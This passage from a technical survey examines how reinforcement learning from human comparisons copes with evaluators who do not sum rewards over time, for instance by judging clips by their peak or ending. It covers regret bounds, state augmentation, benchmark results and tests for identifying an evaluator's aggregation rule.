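All these results describe a program that has finished learning. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies one that keeps asking for comparisons while it acts. In each of K episodes, M evaluators compare the program's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. Each evaluator's probability of preferring the program's behaviour may deviate from an ideal evaluator's. The only restriction is that each evaluator's deviations, added up over all episodes, stay within a budget ω.

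Shi and colleagues measure performance by how often the ideal evaluator would prefer the program's behaviour to the reference, and add up the shortfall from the best policy over all K episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their method's total shortfall is at most √(K/M) + ω, where M is the number of evaluators. No method can guarantee less than the larger of the two terms. The first term comes from random noise in the choices and shrinks as evaluators are added. The second comes from the evaluators' deviations from the ideal, and adding evaluators does not reduce it if they all deviate in the same way.

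An aggregation rule causes the same kind of deviation in every episode. If it shifts the choice probabilities by 5 percentage points on average, the budget has to be at least 0.05K.

| Episodes (K) | Noise term, 1 evaluator | Noise term, 25 evaluators | Budget for a 5-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 50,000 |

The noise term per episode shrinks towards zero, but the bias term stays at 0.05. Shi and colleagues point out that when the budget grows in proportion to K, no method can guarantee that the average shortfall disappears.

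The shortfall also depends on whether the program allows for the bias. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a standard method that treats the choices as unbiased has a shortfall of about ω√K or K, whichever is smaller. With one evaluator, K = 10,000 episodes and a budget of ω = 10, this is about 1,000, compared with 110 for their method. Their method avoids the extra loss by giving less weight to comparisons about which the program is very uncertain.

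However, the budget depends only on the size of a deviation, not its direction. In the earlier example with a fading and a rising segment, an evaluator who sums picks the fading one 88% of the time, and one who averages picks it 60% of the time. This 28-point deviation uses up the budget quickly, even though averaging over clips of equal length is harmless. The bounds are therefore worst cases, and the exact criterion is the better guide to which constant biases do damage.

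### When the verdict is the goal

Shi and colleagues allow the true objective to be any function of a whole trajectory. If the true objective is the evaluator's own judgement, a peak evaluator makes no errors and the error budget can be zero. But the agent then has to maximise the expected peak, and a reward defined on ordinary states may not be able to express that goal.

Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) give a small example in *To the Max*. An agent receives 6 for its first step and reaches a middle state. There it can gamble, receiving 12 or 0 with equal chances, or play safe, receiving 9 or 7 with equal chances. The highest reward of the episode averages 9 if the agent gambles (12 or 6) and 8 if it plays safe (9 or 7), so gambling is better.

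Viewed from the middle state alone, the ranking is the other way round. The gamble is worth 6 on average and the safe option 8. What makes the gamble attractive is that the agent already has a 6, so a bad outcome costs it little. The right choice depends on the first reward:

| First reward | Expected peak if it gambles | Expected peak if it plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 9 | 8 |

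If the first reward is always 6, a designer can solve the problem by attaching a high reward to gambling. This stops working when the first reward varies. Suppose it is 6 or 0 with equal probability, and the agent reaches the same middle state either way. An agent that remembers its first reward gambles after a 6 and plays safe after a 0, for an expected peak of 8.5, compared with 7.5 for always gambling and 8 for always playing safe.

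An agent cannot learn the better policy from any reward of the form r̂(s,a). The sum of rewards from the middle state onward does not depend on what the agent received earlier, so an action that is best after a 6 is also best after a 0. Such a reward can at most make the two actions equally good, which leaves the choice to chance. The summed-reward model produces rewards of this form, so even unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation would not help.

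If no reward is negative, the sum over an episode of H steps is at least as large as the peak and at most H times as large. An agent that maximises the sum therefore achieves at least 1/H of the best expected peak, and an agent that maximises the peak achieves at least 1/H of the best expected sum. For 50 steps, this guarantees only 2% of the best value. For example, fifty steps worth 0.5 each have a larger sum than a single step worth 20, but their peak is 40 times smaller.

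### Remembering the best reward so far

The remedy is to add the missing information to the state, a technique called state augmentation. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method. Each step's new reward is how much that step changes the evaluation of the episode so far. The augmented state includes whatever the agent must remember to calculate this change.

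For the peak rule, the agent only has to remember the best reward so far, h. The first step keeps its own reward. After that, a step worth r has a new reward of

max(0, r − h),

and h then becomes the larger of h and r. In the example, h is 6 in the middle state. The gamble now pays 6 or 0, and the safe option pays 3 or 1. Adding the first 6 gives averages of 9 and 8, which are the expected peaks.

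Each new reward is the difference between two successive verdicts, so the intermediate verdicts cancel and the rewards always add up to the final one. Nägele and colleagues prove that every policy on the augmented states has the same expected return under the new rewards as under the original objective. Standard reinforcement-learning methods therefore apply, along with their guarantees. For the worst-step rule, the agent remembers the worst reward so far, h, and the new reward is min(0, r − h), where r is the current step's original reward. For the average, it remembers the running total and the number of steps.

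The same recipe works for the peak-end rule, provided that the agent also remembers the previous reward, ℓ. The new reward is then

½ [max(0, r − h) + r − ℓ].

For the rising segment, with rewards of 0, 0, 1, 4 and 3, this gives 0, 0, 1, 3 and −0.5, which add up to the peak-end verdict of 3.5. The last step has a negative reward because it lowers the ending reward without raising the peak.

Veviurko and colleagues show that, when outcomes are random, the usual calculation backwards from the end of the episode fails if the sum is replaced with a maximum and the states are left unchanged. The calculation averages the gamble to 6 and the safe option to 8 before comparing each average with the 6 already received. It therefore values the two options at 6 and 8, so the agent plays safe. Their method keeps the best reward so far as part of the state. With discounting, it divides the remembered reward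 by γ at each step, since a later reward has to be larger to beat an earlier one.

Agents can learn objectives that are not sums over time. In two simulated tasks where a robot arm pushes or slides a puck to a target, Veviurko and colleagues found that an agent maximising the peak reward learned to reach the target, while the standard version of the same algorithm failed. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to land a spacecraft while limiting its top speed. Penalising the maximum speed gave a better trade-off between speed and landing well than penalising the sum of squared speeds.

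In these experiments, the designers supplied the step rewards, but a program that learns from comparisons has to infer them. On the augmented states, a peak verdict is a sum of step rewards, so the summed-reward model could fit a peak evaluator's choices perfectly. But the program can't compute the best reward so far without the step rewards it is trying to learn. It could avoid this circularity by treating the whole history as the state. Each history would then be a separate state, and comparisons of the histories the program had seen would provide no information about the rest unless it had some way to generalise.

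## Experiments with simulated and human evaluators

Researchers have often tested the summed-reward model with evaluators who make random errors, but seldom with evaluators who weigh moments unequally. The main exception is *B-Pref*, a 2021 benchmark that includes a simulated evaluator that gives more weight to later moments. Better learning methods have since appeared, but researchers still use the benchmark's evaluators.

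### The late-favouring evaluator

Lee and colleagues began with an ideal evaluator, which always picks the clip with the larger sum, and changed one feature at a time. The late-favouring evaluator ("Myopic") weights step t by 0.9^(H−t) and always picks the clip with the larger weighted sum. A noisy evaluator follows the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, and a mistaken one reverses the ideal choice 10% of the time. Another evaluator skips pairs in which both clips are poor, and another calls two clips equal when their sums are close.

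Lee and colleagues compared two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks (pressing a button and sweeping a ball into a hole). Both methods fit a plain sum of rewards. PrefPPO is an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE has the agent explore before any feedback, so that the first clips are varied, and rescores all past experience whenever the learned reward changes. Lee and colleagues scored the walking tasks by the agent's true return divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward, and the arm tasks by success rate.

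Both methods did fairly well with the ideal evaluator and with the two that skip pairs or rate them as equal, but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. Lee and colleagues show the scores in charts rather than tables, and they do not name the late-favouring evaluator among the harmful ones in their discussion.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *RIME* and published the numbers. The table gives their results for PEBBLE as means and standard deviations. Walking scores are true returns, and arm scores are success rates in percent. The last column averages over five error rates, up to 30%.

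| Task | Ideal | Late-favouring | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 877 ± 44 | 763 ± 166 | 692 ± 193 |
| Four-legged walking | 620 ± 194 | 623 ± 200 | 209 ± 107 |
| Pressing a button | 100 ± 0 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 50 ± 30 |
| Hammering | 37 ± 45 | 48 ± 40 | 26 ± 32 |

Mistakes lowered performance more than favouring late steps did on every task, even though the agents received at least twice as many comparisons at error rates of 20% and above. The gap was smaller at the 10% error rate that Lee and colleagues used. At that rate, PEBBLE scored 749 on two-legged walking, close to its score with the late-favouring evaluator, and 93% on the button task.

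Cheng and colleagues also tested two other methods on the same four tasks, which makes twelve comparisons between the ideal and the late-favouring evaluator. Scores were lower with the late-favouring evaluator in six comparisons, higher in four and the same in two. Only one difference exceeds two standard errors, a drop from 959 to 952 on two-legged walking. But with five runs per score, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss. One method's score fell from 683 to 526 on four-legged walking and from 67% to 42% on hammering, but neither drop is statistically clear.

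### Why the bias did so little harm

The late-favouring evaluator may make more wrong choices than the mistaken one. If steps are independent and sums are roughly normally distributed, the weighted and plain sums of a 50-step clip have a correlation of 0.61. The late-favouring evaluator then picks the clip with the smaller sum in arccos(0.61)/π = 29% of pairs. For 25-step clips, it does so in 20% of pairs.

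Neighbouring steps in a walking task are strongly correlated, because speed and posture change little between them. The next table repeats the calculation for 50-step clips in which the correlation between two steps shrinks geometrically with the distance between them. The last column gives the error rate for fairly clear cases, where the two sums differ by one standard deviation of such differences.

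| Evaluator | Wrong choices, all pairs | Wrong choices, clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Late-favouring, independent steps | 29% | 22% |
| Late-favouring, neighbours correlated at 0.95 | 21% | 10% |
| Late-favouring, neighbours correlated at 0.99 | 11% | 0.2% |
| Mistaken | 10% | 10% |

In the third row, the late-favouring evaluator errs about as often as the mistaken one, but almost only when the clips are nearly equal in value. Such errors raise the model's loss only slightly. If the model gives the better clip a 55% chance of being chosen and the evaluator picks the other, the loss is 0.80 instead of 0.60. If the model gives the better clip a 99% chance, the loss from a reversed choice is 4.6 instead of 0.01, so a few reversals of clear cases can change the fit considerably. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which tests only noisy and mistaken evaluators, similarly argues that mistakes affect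 easy and hard comparisons alike, producing choices that "no reward function can explain".

The tasks also suited the model. Recency weighting does the least harm when clips are cut at random, steps are independent and log-odds are small. *B-Pref* cuts its clips at random and uses dense rewards, which the agent earns at nearly every step. A steady gait has no long preparation before a reward, so the order of the time steps should matter little. In the arm tasks, recency weighting should raise the learned reward for approaching the target, but the agent has to do that anyway.

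Two features made the experiment harder than the theory requires. The late-favouring evaluator makes no random errors, so small log-odds do not explain the result. The program also drew many pairs at random but asked only about those on which three learned reward models disagreed most. Lee and colleagues found that selecting uncertain pairs produces more near-ties, which are the pairs this evaluator is most likely to get wrong.

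### Conditions the benchmark left out

Lee and colleagues chose dense rewards because an agent with sparse rewards also has the separate problem of finding any reward. Their result is therefore weak evidence about tasks that give a reward only when the agent reaches a goal, where recency weighting can exaggerate the goal's reward.

They also did not use whole episodes, where the model can fit recency weighting perfectly by distorting the reward. With the same weights, the last 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode would carry 99.5% of the total weight. Because *B-Pref* never compares clips of different lengths, it cannot show the effects of duration neglect.

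None of the evaluators in *B-Pref* follows the peak or peak-end rule. The earlier formula suggests that how much a peak evaluator distorts the fitted reward would depend heavily on how fast rewards change. With 50 independent steps, an improvement in a step at the 90th percentile would count for only 0.9⁴⁹ = 0.6% of its true value in the fitted reward. If rewards stayed constant for ten steps at a time, a clip would contain about five independent values, and the same improvement would count for 0.9⁴ = 66%. Real clips could fall anywhere between these cases, so the *B-Pref* result for recency weighting is a poor guide to the effect of a peak evaluator.

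Even for recency weighting, the scores measure only how well the agent performed. Lee and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the true reward for the ideal evaluator and found a reasonable match. They did not make this plot for the late-favouring evaluator, where it could show whether the model overrates preparatory steps, as in the example of the reaching robot.

### Recent tests mix the bias with other errors

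Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, combined the late-favouring evaluator with other errors. They trained simulated robots for users with different tastes, such as a preferred running speed. Their evaluators compared 25-step clips using the same 0.9 weights, added Bradley–Terry noise, skipped poor pairs, called close pairs equal and reversed 10% of their remaining choices.

The standard approach in this study fits a separate reward to each user's choices and trains one agent on each reward. With 12 users, satisfaction averaged over four tasks was 0.245 with ideal choices and 0.251 with imperfect ones. With 100 users, it was 0.258 and 0.231. The five errors in the imperfect choices therefore had a small and inconsistent combined effect, which suggests that the late-favouring weights were not very harmful here. However, satisfaction was low even with ideal choices, which Kim and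 Choi attribute to the difficulty of training agents on some users' rewards. That difficulty could hide the effect of a biased reward.

In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), simulated users labeled single 50-step clips as good or bad. For each label, the program drew one of the five kinds of error at random, and the errors changed either 16% or 28% of labels. The results do not show the effect of each kind of error separately.

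Other recent work leaves out time weighting. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) tests robustness by reversing 10%, 20% or 40% of human choices at random. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses simulated evaluators that err more often on some kinds of behaviour than on others. These errors are systematic, but they do not come from giving some moments of a clip more weight than others.

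### Human choices and scripted choices

Human choices may contain an aggregation bias, but nobody can isolate it in experiments with people. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no robotics background to compare clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. The students knew only the goal, and nearly 40% of their choices disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task.

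Cheng and colleagues treat this figure as an error rate. The students may have made careless mistakes, but they may also have judged by the most spectacular moment or had a different idea of a good backflip. The figure is also not comparable with the error rates calculated above, because the program again selected pairs for which its predictions were uncertain.

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) compared human and scripted choices more systematically. The scripted evaluator picked the clip with the larger sum of task rewards. The human evaluators were the researchers themselves, who watched three-second clips of 100 steps. The researchers fitted two reward models to each set of choices. One was the plain summed-reward model. The other, the Preference Transformer model, lets each step's reward depend on what came before and learns how much weight to give each step.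 The researchers then relabelled recorded behaviour with the fitted rewards and trained agents on it.

The table gives average scores. For the maze and walking tasks, a score of 100 is expert-level performance, and for the arm tasks the score is the success rate in percent.

| Tasks | Trained on the task reward | Summed, scripted choices | Summed, human choices | Transformer, scripted choices | Transformer, human choices |
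|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 58.8 | 26.3 | 20.2 | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 79.6 | 62.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 77.3 | 72.8 | 77.6 | 74.7 |

The summed-reward model did worse with human choices than with simulated ones in all three groups, while the more flexible model lost much less or gained, as one would expect if people do not sum rewards over time. But across the twelve individual data sets, the summed-reward model scored lower with human choices in eight and higher in four. About three-quarters of its drop on hopping and walking comes from a single data set, where its score fell from 62.8 to 11.6.

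Kim, Park and colleagues chart how often human and scripted evaluators agreed, and describe the disagreement as "quite high" on all tasks. In one pair of maze clips, the scripted evaluator preferred a robot that was closer to the goal but had flipped onto its back, while the human preferred the other robot. In another pair, the scripted evaluator ignored a walking robot's fall. People also considered which way a robot was heading.

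These differences probably have more to do with the step rewards than with aggregation. The written instructions told the human evaluators to mark down a robot that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other robot. The task reward did not fully capture these faults, so even a person who summed perfectly would have disagreed with it. Marking down a robot that is heading the wrong way or about to fall is also consistent with foresight, and Knox and colleagues found that a clip's start and end states affect people's choices. Bewley and Lecue warn that evaluators may even react to outcomes that an agent nearly reached.

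Preference Transformer gave its largest weights to moments such as a turn towards the goal or a flip. This is weak evidence for a peak rule, because people had been instructed to attend to such moments. A large learned weight also does not prove that people overweighted that step, since weights cannot be separated from rewards using choices alone.

No experiment seems to have measured how people weight the steps of an agent's behaviour when they compare short clips. Such an experiment would need a known reward for every step and pairs of clips that differ in when the rewards arrive. It also seems that no experiment has fitted a summed reward to a simulated peak or peak-end evaluator, or measured how much policy loss an aggregation bias causes when the evaluators are human.

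### Short-sighted demonstrators

Experiments on learning from demonstrations, rather than comparisons, give direct evidence that using the wrong model of a person can do serious harm. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various planning biases in *Human irrationality*. A program then inferred their rewards on the usual assumption that they were noisily rational, meaning that they chose better actions more often but made random errors. When the bias was systematic, the inferred reward could be worse than the program's guess before it saw any demonstrations.

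One example uses a small grid with a large reward far away and a smaller one nearby. A person who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the distant reward and walks to the nearby one. The program models the person as having considered both, so it infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

In many cases, the program avoided this kind of error if it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. Either of two models of short-sightedness, a limited planning horizon or heavy discounting, could also replace the other and still work better than assuming noisy rationality.

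With the correct model, a biased person can reveal more than a rational one. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their reward was. The program gave the true reward a typical probability of 25%, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed, so the typical probability rose to 50%.

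These results come from simulated people who planned their own actions, whereas an evaluator judges actions that an agent has already taken. The term "myopic" also describes opposite biases in the two cases. A myopic planner neglects later rewards, as an evaluator with primacy weighting does, while the Myopic evaluator in *B-Pref* neglects earlier ones.

Chan and colleagues also simulated people who plan for the highest single reward instead of the largest sum, citing duration neglect as the reason. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the peak rule. But such a planner seeks out peaks, and the program learns from a demonstration of the route taken, which may reveal a good deal about the other rewards along the way, whereas a peak evaluator who compares finished clips can leave those rewards hidden. Hong and colleagues' study of nearly correct models also used demonstrations.

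### When the learner overvalues peaks

Reward peaks can distort an agent's behaviour even if the reward is correct, because the agent must also estimate how much reward each course of action will bring. Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026), in *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, trained a small neural network to estimate the values of two ten-step paths. The steady path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The other gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.95, the steady path has a discounted return of 16.05 and the other 12.81, but under some settings the network gave the second path the higher value.

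The error depends on a common technique called eligibility traces. When a reward differs from what the network predicted, a trace passes part of the correction back to earlier states. The parameter λ controls how far back the correction goes, from only the latest state (λ = 0) to the whole path (λ = 1). The network preferred the wrong path when λ was between about 0.15 and 0.50.

Veselý and colleagues attribute this to the size of the corrections. With a fixed learning rate, an unexpected reward of 10 changes the network far more than an unexpected reward of 2. Because the same weights produce the estimates for every state, one large correction can also raise the estimates for other states and outweigh many small corrections. The error disappeared with RMSprop, a training method that divides each correction by the typical size of recent ones. PEBBLE's agents use Adam, which rescales corrections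 in a similar way, so this error probably had little effect on the *B-Pref* results.

Veselý and colleagues suggest that the human peak-end rule may arise in the same way. Their evidence is thin because it comes from one artificial task and includes no human data. The path with the peak also has the better ending, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the network's error. In reward learning, an agent's preference for peaks does not prove that its evaluators judged by peaks, because the preference could also come from an error in the learner. Retraining the agent on the known true reward would separate the two explanations, since the preference would remain only if it came from the learner.

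## Ways to recover the reward from evaluators who do not sum

A few well-chosen pairs of clips can show which aggregation rule an evaluator follows, even if the experimenter does not know what any step is worth. Recovering the reward is harder because models that allow unequal weights can fit the same choices with very different rewards, even though they often predict choices better than the plain sum does.

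### Three tests of the aggregation rule

In the order test, the evaluator compares two clips that contain the same steps in opposite orders. If the weights on the two positions are w₁ and w₂, the log-odds of preferring (a, b) to (b, a) are

[w₁r(a) + w₂r(b)] − [w₁r(b) + w₂r(a)] = (w₂ − w₁)[r(b) − r(a)].

An evaluator who sums is indifferent, while one who favours late steps prefers the clip that ends with the better step.

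The peak rule also ignores order, so detecting it requires a replacement test. The evaluator compares (a, b) with (c, b), and the experimenter repeats the comparison with other steps in place of b. Under any weighted sum, the log-odds of choosing (a, b) are w₁[r(a) − r(c)], whatever b is. Under the peak rule, they are zero when b is better than both a and c.

In the length test, evaluators compare a clip with a longer version that adds a final step, which is bad but less bad than the steps before it. An evaluator who sums prefers the shorter clip, while one who averages or judges by the ending prefers the longer clip, as most students did in the cold-water experiment.

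The table gives the log-odds of preferring the clip named first, with β = 1 and with g = 0.5 for recency and primacy weighting. In the last column, the peak-end rule takes the worst step as the peak, because every step is unpleasant.

| Rule | Order: (0, 2) over (2, 0) | Replacement, b = 0: (1, 0) over (0, 0) | Replacement, b = 2: (1, 2) over (0, 2) | Length: (−3, −3, −1) over (−3, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
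| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Recency weighting | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Primacy weighting | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Best step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Worst step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Last step | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Peak-end | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

No two rows have the same pattern of signs and zeros, so the experimenter can tell these rules apart without knowing β.

An order test can detect a mild bias with far fewer comparisons if the swapped steps are far apart. Suppose g = 0.94, which roughly matches the weights Lim and colleagues estimated for four pictures. If an experimenter swaps two neighbouring steps worth 0 and 2, the evaluator prefers the better ending only 53% of the time, and it takes about 1,100 comparisons for the difference from 50% to reach two standard errors. If the experimenter instead swaps the first and last steps of a 25-step clip, the evaluator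 prefers the better ending 82% of the time, and about ten comparisons are enough.

Foresight can distort the order and length tests, because the two clips may end in states with different prospects. For the order test, the experimenter can choose steps that leave the agent in the same state in either order, such as collecting a coin early or late. For the length test, it helps to tell evaluators that nothing happens after the last frame. The replacement test avoids the problem if a and c start in the same state and lead to the same state, since both clips then have the same beginning and the same prospects.

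An evaluator who does not follow the peak rule could also produce log-odds that shrink when b is very good. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) describes people who divide a fixed amount of attention among the rewards in a sequence, giving more to large rewards and less to each reward as the sequence gets longer. The model is about choices between future payments, but an evaluator of clips might behave in the same way. If, for example, the weights add up to 1 and are proportional to eʳ, raising the first step from 0 to 1 adds 0.73 to the verdict when the other step is worth 0. When the other step is worth 2, the same improvement lowers the verdict by 0.03 because it draws attention away from the better step. Repeating the test with several values of b would help distinguish this rule from the peak rule, under which an improvement never lowers the verdict.

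### When steps cannot change places

The order test requires that the two steps can occur in either order. A robot has to reach for a cup before it can grab it, so no genuine clip shows the grab first. An experimenter could splice the frames in the wrong order, but evaluators might then rate the clip lower because it looks wrong. If the state includes a clock, no step can occur at another position, so the order test is impossible for every pair.

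When the state includes a clock, the replacement test can still reveal a peak rule if two actions lead to the same state and there are at least two ways to continue from there. It cannot reveal recency or primacy weighting, because every comparison involves the same unknown weight w₁. The test fails for text because the state contains everything written so far, so the same sentence after two different openings counts as two different steps. If the sentence's effect on the verdict changes with the opening, the evaluator may be using a peak rule, or the sentence may really be worth more after one opening than after the other.

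The length test needs only an episode that can stop at either of two points, with no reordering. However, it cannot distinguish an evaluator who averages from one who favours endings. The experimenter must also know that the added step is bad in itself, and comparisons between clips cannot establish this if the evaluator ignores duration.

### Models that replace the plain sum

One way to generalise the summed-reward model is to give it a memory. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* uses the verdict

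V(σ) = Σ r̂(s_t, a_t, h_t), where h_t = δ(h_(t−1), s_t, a_t).

Here h is a hidden state that summarises what has happened so far, and δ is the rule that updates it. The program learns r̂ and δ together, using a neural network that carries information from one step to the next. It trains on numerical scores for whole trajectories, not on comparisons. This is called "multiple-instance learning" because each label applies to a group of items rather than a single item.

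The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks. In one, a treasure is worth nothing until the agent has collected a key, but the visible state contains only the agent's position. The table gives mean squared errors on this task.

| Model | Error in total score | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Memory, trained to output the total score | 0.36 | 0.010 |
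| Memory, trained to output step rewards that add up to the total | 0.39 | 0.001 |

An agent can use the learned reward if it also receives the hidden state. Agents trained this way with the best model came close to the performance of agents that had the true reward and hidden information, and outperformed them on two of the five tasks. Agents that had the true reward but no hidden information did poorly.

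Such a model can in principle fit a peak evaluator exactly by storing the best reward so far in its hidden state. Because it learns the memory and the reward together, it does not need the step rewards in advance. But the agent maximises the peak, which is wrong if the goal is the sum of the step rewards. The experiments do not show how well this would work with people, because all the scores came from a computer and the hidden information concerned the task rather than an evaluator's memory.

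The Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues learns from comparisons and gives each step both a reward and a weight:

V(σ) = Σ w_t r̂_t.

In the Preference Transformer, the reward r̂_t depends on the steps up to t, while the weight w_t depends on the whole clip, and the weights in a clip add up to 1. On the maze tasks with human choices, this model averaged 49, compared with 20 for the plain sum and 24 for a version of the hidden-state model, which has a memory but no weights. The Preference Transformer also beat the hidden-state model on hopping and walking (84 against 71) and on the robot-arm tasks (75 against 69). Memory alone therefore does not explain the improvement, although the two networks also differ in ways other than the weights.

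To train an agent, Kim and colleagues keep r̂_t and discard the weights. This removes the evaluator's bias if the weights have captured it, but the agent inherits any bias that has ended up in r̂_t.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take the weights from outside the comparisons. They give the program one expert demonstration and measure the distance d_t between each step of a clip and the most similar step in the demonstration. The weights are

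w_t = exp(−d_t/τ) / Σ exp(−d_k/τ),

where the sum runs over all steps k in the clip. Steps that resemble the expert's behaviour count more, and a large τ makes the weights equal. The program then fits an ordinary step reward r̂(s,a) to the weighted sum, and the agent can use this reward without a memory or weights.

The table gives success rates on simulated robot-arm tasks after 200 comparisons.

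| Tasks and evaluators | Plain sum | Preference Transformer | Weights from a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tasks, simulated | 42% | 39% | 69% |
| Closing a box, simulated | 2% | 1% | 41% |
| Closing a box, human | Not reported | 19% | 56% |
| Sweeping into a hole, simulated | 25% | 54% | 64% |
| Sweeping into a hole, human | Not reported | 39% | 70% |

Directly imitating the demonstration closed the box only 18% of the time. On a peg-unplugging task, the weights also brought the distribution of learned rewards closer to the true one, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 4.46 to 0.48.

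These gains do not show that the weights match how people judge clips. If the simulated evaluators summed the task reward, as such evaluators usually do, then the plain sum was already the correct model and the weights must have helped in some other way. Gao and colleagues observe that the plain model gave nearly the same reward to every step. The loss separates two clips more and more weakly as the preferred one's lead grows, with a slope of 0.27 when the scores differ by 1 and 0.007 when they differ by 5. It never stops separating them, although Gao and colleagues argue that it does once the preferred clip scores higher. With unlimited comparisons from an evaluator who sums, the flat rewards would disappear, so the demonstration may mainly have made up for a shortage of data.

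*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) applies the idea of a peak to a different kind of data, 876 corrections from 120 people who watched a robot arm move objects and could interrupt it. The peak-and-drop model assumes that the value of the robot's behaviour rises until some unknown moment and then falls until the person steps in, so each pair of neighbouring moments becomes a comparison. The program alternates between estimating when the peak occurs and estimating the value function. A simpler model assumes that the value falls all the way to the interruption.

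| Model | Error in inferring the robot's goal (divergence) | Error in predicting the interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Peak-and-drop | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |
| Steady decrease | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |

The simpler model did better on both measures, so the data do not support the peak. They are also not evidence against the peak rule for clips, because the model describes how approval changes over time, not how people combine moments into a verdict. Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a robot with the learned values, and doing so would risk mistaking value for reward.

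### Better predictions without a better reward

As with recency weighting, choices in all the weighted models depend only on the product of weight and reward. If the weight can depend on what happens in a step, this product can be split differently for each kind of step. An evaluator who gives a crash a reward of −5 and a weight of 2 makes the same choices as one who gives it a reward of −10 and a weight of 1. An agent that can gain 7 units elsewhere by crashing should crash if the reward is −5 and avoid crashing if it is −10, but no number of comparisons will show which reward is correct.

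Requiring the weights to add up to 1, as in the Preference Transformer, does not solve the problem. A clip's verdict can then be any number between its lowest and highest step rewards, so if the weights can vary freely from clip to clip, any reward function fits perfectly as long as every verdict lies within its clip's range. For example, a verdict of 2 could come from rewards of 3 and 0 with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, or from rewards of 30 and −10 with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The rewards sum to 3 in the first case and 20 in the second.

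A real network's weights are not completely free, and it may tend to learn sensible rewards. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that their network did on several tasks. But that tendency comes from the network's design, not from the evaluators' choices, so accurate predictions of new choices do not confirm it.

Models with a memory have a similar problem, because they can move reward between steps without changing the total. In the task with the key, the network that output only total scores predicted them about 20 times better than the plain sum did. The step rewards derived from it were no better on average than those from the plain sum, although their error varied widely between runs. This matters when someone wants to know what the individual steps are worth. It is harmless if the verdict is the goal, because an agent that also sees the hidden state still maximises the same total.

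Bewley and Lecue respond to this ambiguity by estimating a score for each trajectory and dividing it equally among the steps, on the grounds that nobody can know in advance which steps were responsible. They had also tried fitting the step rewards jointly by least squares, but this gave extreme values to kinds of behaviour that appeared only in unusually good or bad trajectories, even if they lasted a single step. Equal division is more stable, but it does not correct an evaluator's bias, because whatever the evaluator overweights still raises the scores of the trajectories that contain it.

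### Assumptions that separate weights from rewards

If the weights depend only on position, the program can estimate them by showing the evaluator the same steps at different positions. Replacing c with a changes the log-odds of the verdict by w₁[r(a) − r(c)] in the first position and by w₂[r(a) − r(c)] in the second. If these changes are 0.5 and 1, the second weight is twice the first, whatever the rewards are. Only a common scale and an additive constant then remain undetermined.

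In the earlier example of paths A and B, the evaluator gave the first step half the weight of the second. A program that also had evaluations of the step worth 5 in second place would detect this difference, correct for it and choose path A. The method fails if each step can occur at only one position, or if the weights depend on the rewards themselves, as they do in *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting*.

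Comparisons of single steps require a weaker assumption. When a clip has only one step, all eight rules in the table of tests give the reward of that step. The log-odds of preferring step a to step b are therefore r(a) − r(b), and enough of these comparisons determine the reward up to a constant. This works even when each step appears at only one position in longer clips. If longer clips imply contributions of 2.5 and 3, and single-step comparisons show that the steps are worth 5 and 3, the weights must be 0.5 and 1.

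Single-step comparisons can also reveal penalties that a peak evaluator ignores in longer clips. The evaluator of the kitchen robot never marked down a clip for a spill if it also showed the robot plating a dish. When the spill appears by itself, the same evaluator prefers wiping the counter 88% of the time, which reveals the gap of 2. A very large penalty is harder to measure. If the gap were 10, the evaluator would choose the spill only about once in 22,000 comparisons. If intermediate mishaps exist, the experimenter could instead compare a chain of them, each 2 units worse than the last, and add up the log-odds.

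All this assumes that evaluators can judge a step without considering its consequences. Gao and colleagues avoid this assumption by using a demonstration, but they assume instead that people attend most to steps that resemble an expert's. If a step's true weight is 0.5 but the program uses 0.25, the reward it infers will be twice as large as it should be.

### Shorter clips and static displays

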